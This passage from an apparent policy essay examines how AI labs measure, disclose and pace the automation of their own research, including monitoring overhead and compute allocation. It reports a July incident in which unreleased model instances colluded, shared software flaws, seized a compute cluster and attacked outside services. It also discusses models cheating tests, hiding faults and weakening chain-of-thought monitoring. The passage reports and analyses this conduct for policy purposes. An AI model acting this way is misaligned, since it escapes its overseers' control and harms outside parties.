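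Small choices change this result. The middle of METR's interval on a logarithmic scale is 2.05, and a curve centered there instead of on 1.9 gives a 56 percent chance. The calculation also leaves out disagreement about method, though METR's alternative analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. The chance that Anthropic was over the line in October was therefore roughly even, and further analysis of the same data would not have made the answer much clearer.

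A lab in this position can ask whether it would be worse to miss a real crossing or to apply safeguards it did not need. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, applying safeguards is worthwhile once the chance of being over the threshold exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). The last column of the table shows the estimate at which the chance reaches that level, if the uncertainty stays as wide as METR's.

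| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act when the chance of being over exceeds | Estimate at which that happens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 2.0 |
| 2 times | 33% | 1.9 |
| 5 times | 17% | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 9% | 1.6 |

Anthropic's published estimates had been rising before METR's report. According to Zvi, the system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. A lab that considered a miss five times as bad as a false alarm would have acted on the Haiku figure without waiting for METR.

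The cost ratio depends on the safeguard. Comprehensive logging takes money and staff time, but a lab can scale it back if the alarm was false. Without logs, the lab may never be able to reconstruct what its agents did. This is serious because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, research agents have insider-level access to a lab's most sensitive code, data and models, and a compromised agent could subtly influence the development of future AI systems. For logging, a ratio of ten or more seems reasonable, which means starting at an estimate of about 1.6 or lower.

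A lab would want to be more certain before pausing, because a pause can make it fall behind competitors and may do little for safety if they continue.

A single threshold therefore shouldn't trigger every safeguard. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards. Safeguards such as logging and access controls are useful even if the acceleration turns out to be 1.6, so the usual objection to early triggers, that repeated false alarms teach people to ignore them, has little force for them.

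Waiting for better data also has a drawback. If a lab is progressing at twice its earlier rate and takes six months to confirm this, it will make a year's worth of progress at the old rate in the meantime.

### What outsiders could measure

Outsiders could judge such cases better if labs reported more than a single estimate of acceleration. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes fourteen metrics. Some help track how much of the research AI does, including how researchers spend their time, how a lab distributes its compute, and the *capital share*, which is the share of R&D spending that goes to things like compute rather than people. Others track oversight, including how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what AI systems have permission to do, and how often they subvert the controls on them.

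Each of these metrics can mislead on its own. A lab's headcount may fall because AI has replaced researchers or because a competitor has hired them. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, the combination is more worrying than either change alone.

They also sort the metrics by how much effort they take to collect. Labs can easily collect permission lists, headcounts and the distribution of compute. Retrospective studies of whether oversight caught the errors it should have caught take the most work, and controlled trials that compare people with AI are also demanding. They recommend that labs confidentially report high-stakes uses, subversion incidents, compute distribution and capital share to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Independent groups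 can already estimate headcounts and compute from public sources.

In the Anthropic case, a regular public breakdown of compute would let outsiders check whether more compute for experiments contributed to the acceleration. METR's finding on training compute left that question open. Records of how researchers spend their time would be better evidence than the Slack polls behind the twelvefold productivity figure.

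OpenAI has published something close to a capital share. According to Inc. Russia, the agents its researchers used in September cost about twice as much, at list prices, as the researchers' pay excluding stock. On those figures, agents account for two-thirds of the combined cost. The true share is probably lower, because OpenAI runs its own models for less than the list price and stock can be a large part of researchers' pay. This ambiguity is a good reason for labs to agree on definitions before they compare results.

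### Voluntary reporting

The labs now publish more than they did a year ago, including Anthropic's risk reports and automation index and OpenAI's figures on research acceleration. But each lab chooses what to measure and when to publish. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting in the industry on what share of AI research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas.

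External review is one way to make voluntary reports more credible. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Reviewers receive the risk report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Anthropic has also begun to place outside evaluators inside the company. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish mentions this separate program in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat.

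The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises too. In late September 2026, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a joint commitment with the White House to strengthen their internal oversight. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes the deadlines the White House set out after a meeting on December 3. By the end of December, the companies are to hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls that monitor whether their models behave as intended. Minimum standards for internal controls are to follow by January 31, 2027.

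In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a path to self-regulation but says it leaves questions open. In a letter to Senate leaders two weeks before the commitment, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They want audits to be mandatory and independent, and the government to set the standards. Both sides can check progress against the joint commitment's timetable. If the auditors have been hired by January and can publish what they find, the case for self-regulation will be stronger.

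Britain is also working on voluntary standards. On November 30, 2026, the government published a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from the AI Security Institute (2026), the state body that tests advanced models. The institute wrote that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute is highly uncertain but believes AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

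Inc. Russia summarizes the reasoning. Partial automation is already a risk, because if agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, labs have to give the checking to other AI systems, and any error those systems miss can affect the next generation of models. Labs also use their best models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, so governments can learn about new capabilities very late. Developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether they stay within that limit.

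The institute plans to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks on monitoring frontier models, transparency about automated research, and risk management. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a letter from 10 Downing Street, says they will be ready for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The letter acknowledges that a lack of compute or data could slow progress, and that many of its figures are the developers' own estimates. Even a government institute with privileged access has to rely on numbers such as Anthropic's 26 percent, which is the best argument for the transparency standards.

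### What the law requires

The laws that are in force or soon will be deal more with dangerous models than with the speed of research. They differ most in how they treat *internal deployment*, a lab's use of its own models in its work.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Most of these duties apply only if the provider places the model on the European market. The act's preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A lab could argue that an unreleased research agent fits this description.

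California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their AI models. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks, by default every three months. They must report serious safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

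New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, was amended to be similar to California's law, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

None of these laws requires a company to disclose how much of its research AI does or how fast that research is progressing. A lab could comply fully with SB 53 without disclosing whether its pace had doubled.

Several proposals would fill this gap. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to disclose AI's role in developing new models. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want more visibility for the government and the public. They propose that the government define in advance the thresholds at which automated AI R&D is likely to pose severe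 risks. Above a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further. He wants the law to require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, and to set safety thresholds that they must meet before going on, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that outside evaluators would work inside the labs with "employee-like access", and that the government could block a model it judged unsafe or even stop its development. These rules would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which removes the company's stated reason for not committing to its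 own recommendations alone. Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, thinks the plan is insufficient.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators need employees to be free to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about that freedom. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

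OpenAI says the three committed a "breach of trust". According to the company, an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

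The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A lab has to be able to enforce its confidentiality rules, especially when others want to steal its models and methods, and employees who talk to evaluators as part of their work need to know what they may say. Both accounts suggest that the boundary was unclear, or at least that the two sides understood it differently. Labs could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing with each evaluator which subjects and documents staff may discuss, and by letting someone outside the chain of command decide disputes.

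Existing protections may not cover a case like this one. California's law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to act, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients. In its policy, Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of the policy from retaliation, and says that no agreement will stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. But these are one company's promises about its own conduct. If outside evaluation becomes part of the law, the people who answer evaluators' questions will need legal protection too.

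### Whether disclosure should be mandatory

The most serious argument against mandatory disclosure is that it could speed up the race, and McCandlish defends Anthropic's redactions on the same grounds. A government archive of what accelerates research at every lab would also be a valuable target for spies.

This argument applies much more to methods than to measurements. A rival would learn a great deal from a description of how agents improved a training procedure, but much less from the share of compute agents use or the number of times they evaded controls. The confidential industry totals that Chan and colleagues suggest would reveal even less. The argument is also weaker for reports that only a few cleared officials or auditors can read, though each additional reader adds some risk of a leak. The size of the acceleration is a harder case, because competitors who learn that a lab has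 doubled its pace know it can be done and may take more risks to catch up.

Companies also have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets, but Anthropic's handling of its threshold suggests that voluntary publication leaves out information the public needs. The company disclosed its determination in a prospectus, where securities law makes it liable for misleading investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. It admitted in the same filings that it had failed to identify an earlier acceleration in time. But securities law protects investors, and a privately held lab has no such duty to the public. A safety law could require every frontier lab to disclose this kind of information just as candidly.

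Opponents can also argue that the metrics are too unreliable to put into law. Labs have no standard method for measuring automation, a change in staff habits can move an index, and a lab that reports honestly may seem more dangerous than one that measures less carefully. A legal threshold of 2 would give companies a reason to report 1.97. Mandatory reporting might also lead some labs to measure less so they have less to disclose.

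These objections are strong against penalties that depend on a single number, but weaker against reporting itself. If the law specifies which measurements every lab must make, no lab can choose to skip them. If it also requires the underlying records, such as how compute was distributed, an auditor can recalculate the result when the methods improve. Metrics are also unlikely to become comparable while each lab defines its own.

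Fist and colleagues raise the broader concern that badly designed government regulation of automated research could do more harm than good. They want any measure to do little harm if the risks never materialize, and to avoid putting cautious labs at a disadvantage or creating an apparatus that a few companies could capture. Confidential reporting on a short list of standard metrics comes close to meeting these conditions. A power to stop development is much harder to reconcile with them, because a mistaken order would do a lot of harm and the government would have to base it on the same uncertain estimates that METR, Anthropic and Cotra disagreed about.

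## Choosing between a gradual and a rapid scale-up

A lab that can accelerate its research doesn't have to go as fast as possible, and it rarely sets the pace in a single decision. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and now works at OpenAI, predicted in his February 2026 essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the labs' effective workforces would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. He expected nearly all the new workers to be AI agents and no single event to mark the change.

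A lab that is scaling up has to decide how many agents to run, how much they may do without approval, how large a jump to make from one model to the next, and how long to test a model before it helps build its successor. It can move quickly on one of these and slowly on another.

### How each choice affects the risk

The *number of agents* affects how often something goes wrong and how much work there is to monitor. If an agent does something seriously out of bounds once in 100,000 working days, a lab with 1,000 agents would have about one such incident every 100 days, and a lab with 100,000 agents would have about one a day.

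Copies of a model also share its faults and can work together. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* (2026), Fist and Khan describe a July incident in which instances of unreleased OpenAI models found ways to communicate during internal testing. The instances exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages and shared the software flaws they had found. They then took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. A lab can reduce the number of agents faster than it can undo any of the other choices, if it still controls the machines they run on.

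An agent's autonomy affects how far a mistake gets before a person sees it. A bad idea may waste a week of work if the agent needs approval for every training run, but it may end up in the next model if the agent can start runs itself.

Tests of one model are good evidence about the next if the *size of the jump* between them is small, but poor evidence if it is large. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. Smarter models also encounter situations less like those in their training, so developers can't be sure the models will apply what they learned about good behavior.

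The step from human-level to superhuman AI may be the hardest to prepare for. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, thinks the companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working through this step, according to Reed's (2026) summary of his 80,000 Hours interview. A lab can take smaller steps. Instead of training a model with nine times the effective compute of the last one (counting gains in efficiency), it could make two threefold jumps and test the model in between. This requires an extra training run and an extra round of tests.

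*Testing time* affects whether a fault can spread from one model to the next. During its months of internal use, a model with an undetected fault could write its successor's training code and might weaken the safeguards people had planned for that successor. This damage is the hardest to undo because the lab may have to retrain every later model.

### An example with three months of testing

Suppose a full round of safety tests takes three months, and after each round the lab fixes the faults it found and tests again. Each new model starts with 16 faults, and each round finds half of those that remain.

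| Time from one model to the next | Complete rounds of tests | Faults left | Successors finished by the end of the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 months | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 month | 0 | 16 | 3 |

If a new generation arrives more often than every three months, each model helps build its successor before its own tests are done. At one generation a month, a model already has three successors by the time its first test results arrive, and its faults may have passed to all of them.

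The lab could require each new model to pass a three-month round of tests before it works on its successor, and use the older model for research in the meantime. The lab would then go without the new model's help for a quarter of a twelve-month generation or half of a six-month one. With three-month generations, the new model would pass its tests just as the lab finished the successor.

Three months is a realistic length for a serious investigation. METR spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic, and Anthropic finished training two more internal models in about that time. METR was studying the company's pace rather than the safety of one model, but a thorough safety review also needs interviews, internal records and time to resolve disagreements.

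AI can speed up some of the testing. If agents do two months of a three-month round ten times as fast and outside review takes the remaining month, the round lasts 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 months. A lab with three-month generations could then complete two rounds per generation instead of one. Even with infinitely fast agents, it could complete only three, because each round would still need a month of outside review. A month is a reasonable assumption because Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days.

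The example also suggests a way to set a speed limit. Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak's plan for keeping people in control of AI. The plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, but Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that labs add speed limits to their safety policies and let a responsible outsider sign off on any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. A lab could tie the limit to testing by promising that no model will work on its successor until that model has passed at least one full round of tests. The permitted speed would then rise if testing became faster, without anyone having to agree on the right number of months.

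### The case for going gradually

People can learn from failures while they are still small. Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method for training AI assistants and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he argues that the Hugging Face incident followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the models did not see people as obstacles and did not aim for full control. OpenAI recovered, but Christiano thinks it could be hard to recover from a similar incident if the models were several generations better.

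A gradual scale-up is valuable whether or not such an incident could grow into a takeover. Many people would doubt that it could, as Zvi notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). A model that cheats on a test might get its high score and then stop seeking further control. Either way, a gradual scale-up gives the lab time to learn from an incident that did little harm, and to understand why the model broke out before training a much stronger one.

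Safeguards and institutions also need time, and more agents can shorten only part of it. If full automation brought very fast progress, Fist and Khan can't rule out weekly or even daily jumps as large as the one to Claude Mythos, whose hacking skills had startled governments. Under California's law, labs submit risk summaries every three months by default, so about 13 weekly jumps would happen between reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that spending more on risk prevention is no longer enough, and that labs must slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention can keep up.

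A gradual scale-up also means fewer untested generations of models build on each other. After METR's report, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, predicted that an AI able to do all parts of AI research would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. Zvi's summary, *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes the concern that the models such a system builds would probably become more misaligned with each development cycle.

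Slowing down does not make models safer by itself. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) identifies three things safe development depends on: progress in safety methods, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to hold back capabilities. A gradual scale-up provides only the third. In the testing example, if the lab with twelve-month generations ran only a single round of tests, it would have the same eight faults as the lab with three-month generations.

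The example also assumes that the tests can find the faults. Christiano warns that when developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If a model learns to hide its faults, four rounds of the same test may make the lab more confident without revealing them. A gradual scale-up is therefore most useful while the lab can still detect failures, which it may not always be able to do.

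### The case for going fast

Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* calls for extreme caution, but it also makes one of the clearest arguments for speed. He thinks the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against dangerous AI that others build or lose control of. As AI gets better at breaking into computers, agents will be able to reach nearly all infrastructure. Defenders have a short time to secure critical systems with the best available models. Later they will need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and invent new forms of protection.

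In the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) calls this reasoning circular because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The reasoning can still be sound if defenders get the stronger models before attackers do and if those models are trustworthy. But a faster scale-up makes it harder to ensure that the models are trustworthy.

The argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Ball observes that the software flaws AI finds already existed, and that a hostile state may have known about them. Software companies can often fix such flaws quickly. But Fist and Khan warn that people may be unable to develop or distribute protection against engineered viruses in time, so faster progress gives defenders less time to prepare.

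Defense is also a better reason to run many agents than to make large jumps between models. Repairing the world's software takes an enormous amount of work, but copies of a model that the lab has already tested can do much of it. Pachocki's argument for much smarter models therefore depends on there being attacks that today's models can't stop.

Competition is another reason for speed. A careful lab that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Amodei wants a slower pace, but warns that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. Christiano also sees risks in not using advanced AI when other companies and countries do, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

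How much competition matters to this choice depends on how close the rivals are and whether they can steal the leader's work. Zvi thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up with the top American labs, even if those labs paused for a substantial period, but he takes the theft of model weights much more seriously. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who has them can run it. If a lab has poor security, moving faster also gives thieves a more capable model to steal. Fist and Khan want the United States to extend its lead so it has more time to manage the risks. A reader objected that extending the lead might mean continuing the acceleration that Fist and Khan want the option to limit. Better security would at least protect the lead without requiring faster research.

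A rapid scale-up would also bring the benefits of AI sooner. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Many more people could die this way if cures are delayed. But a lab may not have to automate its own research to bring about such benefits. Fist and Khan think their proposal to move resources away from the riskiest automated research could spread the benefits more widely.

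In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) fears that a delay could lose the benefits for good. On this view, recent progress depends on a surge of investment, and a pause would frighten investors and probably cause an AI winter, a long period with little funding or progress. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) had already argued that the risk of stopping for an extremely long time is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. This dispute is mainly about a complete stop, whereas a lab that slowed from a new model every three months to one every six would still have two new products a year to show investors.

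A delay can also lead to a larger jump later. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing, raises this concern about a partial pause that bans large training runs while algorithms and hardware keep improving. If such a ban lasted a year, and algorithmic efficiency and available compute each tripled in that time, labs could make a ninefold jump in effective compute as soon as it ended. Without the ban, a lab that trained a new model every six months would have made two threefold jumps and tested the model between them.

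The lab could still take two steps after the ban, but its competitors might not, and the pressure to catch up would be strong. This is a good argument against limits that cover only training runs. If algorithms had also not improved during the year, the jump after the ban would be threefold, the same as one ordinary step.

### Fast research under human control

In *Iron Makes Iron* (November 2026), Ball proposes a rule that would allow fast progress but limit autonomy. The essay's terms *weak recursion* and *strong recursion* roughly match the broad and strict senses of RSI, but Ball applies them to any technology. For example, ironworkers used iron to make more iron, which is weak recursion. Ball sees plenty of evidence of weak recursion at the labs and almost none of strong recursion.

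Ball wants laws to prevent companies from giving AI practical control over its own development, however useful that might be. He would not ban weak recursion, though he thinks it could bring faster progress over the next year than ever before and make AI more dangerous in biology, chemistry and cryptography. He argues that a ban would mean losing economic growth, medical advances and tools that every lab's safety strategy relies on, and would weaken America against its rivals. Instead, he supports outside evaluators inside the labs, disclosure of worrying incidents, strong security and audits.

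But speed makes a limit on autonomy harder to keep. As the 100-day project described earlier shows, the faster agents work, the more tempting it is to drop the human steps. People can also lose practical control while keeping all their formal powers. If a lab develops a new generation of models every month but needs three months to test each one, its executives can approve every new model and still have no completed tests to base their decisions on. Ball's own standard is that people must actually be in control, so his proposal seems to need some limit on speed as well.

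Pachocki wants to direct the automated research toward alignment and monitoring while keeping people involved, and to slow down when confidence in safety falls behind. He observes that major safety advances have come from general AI progress. For example, OpenAI could not monitor a chain of thought until it had built models that reason in writing. If this pattern continues, stopping early would also delay some safety methods.

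The same example supports slowing down. Pachocki reports that monitoring the chain of thought is becoming less reliable because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which labs have to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any reasoning down. He expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, and believes no lab can responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

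Pachocki's two positions are compatible, because the work a lab gives its agents is a separate choice from how fast it trains their successors. OpenAI already chooses what work to prioritize. It believes it could make its models better at mathematical research, but gives priority to self-improvement and automated alignment research. Pachocki does not specify in the essay how little confidence would be too little. He wants that threshold set by mandatory safety standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Until those standards exist, OpenAI has to judge for itself when it is progressing too fast.

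### When to spend a lead

A lab that is ahead can slow down and use the time for safety work without falling behind. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the lab has about six months for this, and has to choose whether to use them before it reaches full automation, when it does, or afterwards.

The main argument for a lab using its lead to slow down early is that it may be unable to slow down later. In a podcast interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues at its current pace. He wants labs to stop improving algorithms now, until they can secure their weights and research secrets. If a lab waits until the middle of an intelligence explosion to slow down, someone may steal its model, and the lab would then be racing against a rival with nearly the same technology. *AI pause* adds that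 a slowdown takes time to implement, so a lab that waits for the last safe moment is likely to miss it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also recommends that labs put strong technical safeguards in place before automating their research.

This choice makes the most sense if the lab's main needs are things that people can build now, such as better security. It makes less sense if the most important safety research is too hard for people but within reach of slightly better AI.

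If the lab waits until research is fully automated, it could have far more research labor. In one scenario in *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, a cautious coalition has 1.5 million AI researchers working for 15 months. That comes to almost 1.9 million researcher-years, more than any group of people could provide. But the people supervising these agents may be able to check only a small part of the work.

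A lab with 100 safety researchers can do 50 person-years of research in six months. After automation, it could put 100,000 agents on safety, but if each person could check the work of only 20, the lab would get checked work from 2,000 agents, or 1,000 agent-years in six months. Waiting until after automation would be better if an agent-year of safety research were worth more than a twentieth of a person-year. If each person could check only one agent, an agent-year would have to be worth more than a full person-year. The calculation leaves out the help that agents already give, which makes doing the research before automation look worse than it is. It also assumes that mistakes in checked work do no harm.

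The order in which AI learns different kinds of research matters too. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times as fast before most areas of safety research do. If so, a lab that stopped at full automation might have agents that were excellent at improving models but still poor at making them safe. It would then have to give up the fastest capability gains in its history for a modest amount of safety research, at the time when competition was most intense.

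A lab that spends its lead after full automation, once the agents are much better than people, would get the best possible help, but it would be assuming that the agents are already trustworthy. Irving's doubt about the step to superhuman AI would fully apply. If the agents were misaligned, extra months of their advice could make matters worse.

Some people also want to save political support for later. *AI pause* describes the idea that society has a limited amount of "pausing credit", and the fear that a pause before AI seemed dangerous would cause a public backlash. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, raises a similar worry that a pause today would not improve the public's understanding of the stakes. *AI pause* questions whether waiting is wise, because political support might grow if an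 early slowdown went well, unlike a lab's lead over a rival, which runs out as the lab uses it.

A lab that plans to wait also has to recognize the right moment. Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion will more likely than not produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20 percent. Anthropic has admitted that it failed to identify an earlier acceleration in time. Zvi argues that a plan should work whether the critical period comes in 2027 or later, which is a reason not to save the whole lead for one predicted date.

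The lab could split its six-month lead between preparation now and safety research later. Better security, agreements with outside evaluators and some safety tests take months however many agents the lab has, and any later slowdown depends on them. If the lab spends two months on this preparation, it has four left for the period when agents can do useful safety research and people can still check it. If security took longer than two months, it would be reasonable to keep using the lead for it, since a theft could erase whatever lead remained.

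## Dividing compute between capabilities, safety research and monitoring

A lab that uses part of its lead for safety work has to give that work chips as well as time. The same chips could train the next model or run more agents, so using them for safety usually slows the lab's progress in capabilities.

### What compute buys

Safety research, like capabilities research, uses compute for training runs, experiments and agents. For example, safety researchers may train a model to see whether a new method makes it more honest. Monitoring also takes compute, because labs that monitor their agents use other AI systems for most of the work of reviewing their agents' activity.

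AI agents have made it harder to decide how to divide compute. When people did the research and labs needed compute only for experiments, a lab could enlarge its safety team by hiring. Now compute also runs agents that do research, so giving the safety team a hundred more agents can leave the pretraining team with a hundred fewer. Chan and colleagues point out that automation could shift a lab's compute toward running models for its own work. OpenAI wrote in September that compute limits research progress and may limit it more as other bottlenecks shrink.

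Safety research is at a disadvantage in competing for compute because its results are harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehavior. A manager who ranked projects by measured gain per chip would tend to favor capabilities research, even without meaning to neglect safety.

### A lasting gain and a running cost

Safety research produces knowledge. If researchers find a training method that makes models more honest, the lab can apply it to a model once and every copy will be more honest, whether the lab runs a thousand agents or a million.

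A lab must keep using compute for monitoring, because each additional hour of agent work has to be checked and the protection ends when the monitoring stops. The usual measure is the *monitoring overhead*, the compute used to monitor agents as a share of the compute those agents use. At a constant overhead, a lab that runs ten times as many agents needs ten times as much compute to monitor them.

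Research can reduce the compute that monitoring needs. Suppose a lab uses 55 units of compute a year on agents, and monitoring them adds 20 percent, or 11 units. A research project that halved this overhead would save 5.5 units a year. If the project used 3 units, the lab would recover them in under seven months, or in half that time if it ran twice as many agents. Monitoring also helps research. One part of OpenAI's system looks for agent behavior that its alignment researchers may want to study, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

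### What OpenAI has reported

The best public figure for monitoring comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. The company estimated the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors, and said this varied substantially between workloads. An OpenAI spokesperson described it as an internal research overhead in a comment reported by The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI also has compute that it doesn't monitor, so the figure is not a share of its total compute.

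OpenAI has increased the amount of compute it monitors. Before the Hugging Face incident in July, it focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as frontier reinforcement learning runs. By August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of the more capable Astra with tools. Diario TI reports that by late October, monitoring also covered all internal traffic from the coding agent Codex.

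Agent use has also grown, from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. If the 20 percent overhead applied to all of that work, monitoring would add about $480 a day to the median researcher's $2,400 of agent time at list prices, and at least $4,600 a day for the heaviest tenth of users. The real cost could be quite different because the August estimate covered a different mix of work.

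OpenAI reported in November that the documented workweeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Some of the growth came from new hires and some from researchers who moved from other work, and the growth sped up after the July incident. This is good evidence that the company changed its priorities, but it doesn't show how much compute these researchers had. If their compute had stayed the same, they would have had 44 percent less of it per workweek.

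OpenAI has also reported that between July 20 and August 6, most of the compute for its reinforcement learning experiments with Astra-class models went to runs that mainly tested safety and security improvements. But this was an emergency, and OpenAI's total compute for reinforcement learning had fallen sharply, so the share is weak evidence of how it divides compute in a normal month.

Counts of published papers are a poor substitute for data on compute. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports a Georgetown University estimate that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research overall and 5 percent of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021. The estimate used a broad definition of safety that includes topics such as bias. OpenAI did not appear as a major contributor to AI research in the data, which shows how much of a lab's work a count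 of papers can miss.

Chan and colleagues note that before labs can report how they distribute their compute, they need a system for classifying the purpose of each job on the cluster.

### The superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on *superalignment*, the problem of keeping AI aligned when it is much smarter than people. It pledged to give this work 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

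Leike said that the company had not kept the commitment. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed it in August 2024. But Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* quotes him making a different promise, to devote at least 20 percent of computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

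The new wording is more generous in one respect, because a share of current compute grows as the company's compute grows. The 2023 pledge was for a fixed amount. If OpenAI's compute had tripled every year, 20 percent of what it had in 2023 would be less than 1 percent of what it had in 2026.

It is weaker in another respect, because "safety efforts" can include much more than research on aligning superhuman AI. A company could count content filters, security and monitoring of its own agents, much of which it might have paid for anyway. Without a definition and a published breakdown, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept either version of the promise.

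How the work is organized has also made safety spending harder to separate from other research spending. In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A merger can put safety researchers closer to the training runs they want to influence, and OpenAI says it has since moved safety work deeper into model development. But the merger also leaves no separate safety department whose budget anyone could compare from year to year.

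### A budget of 100 units

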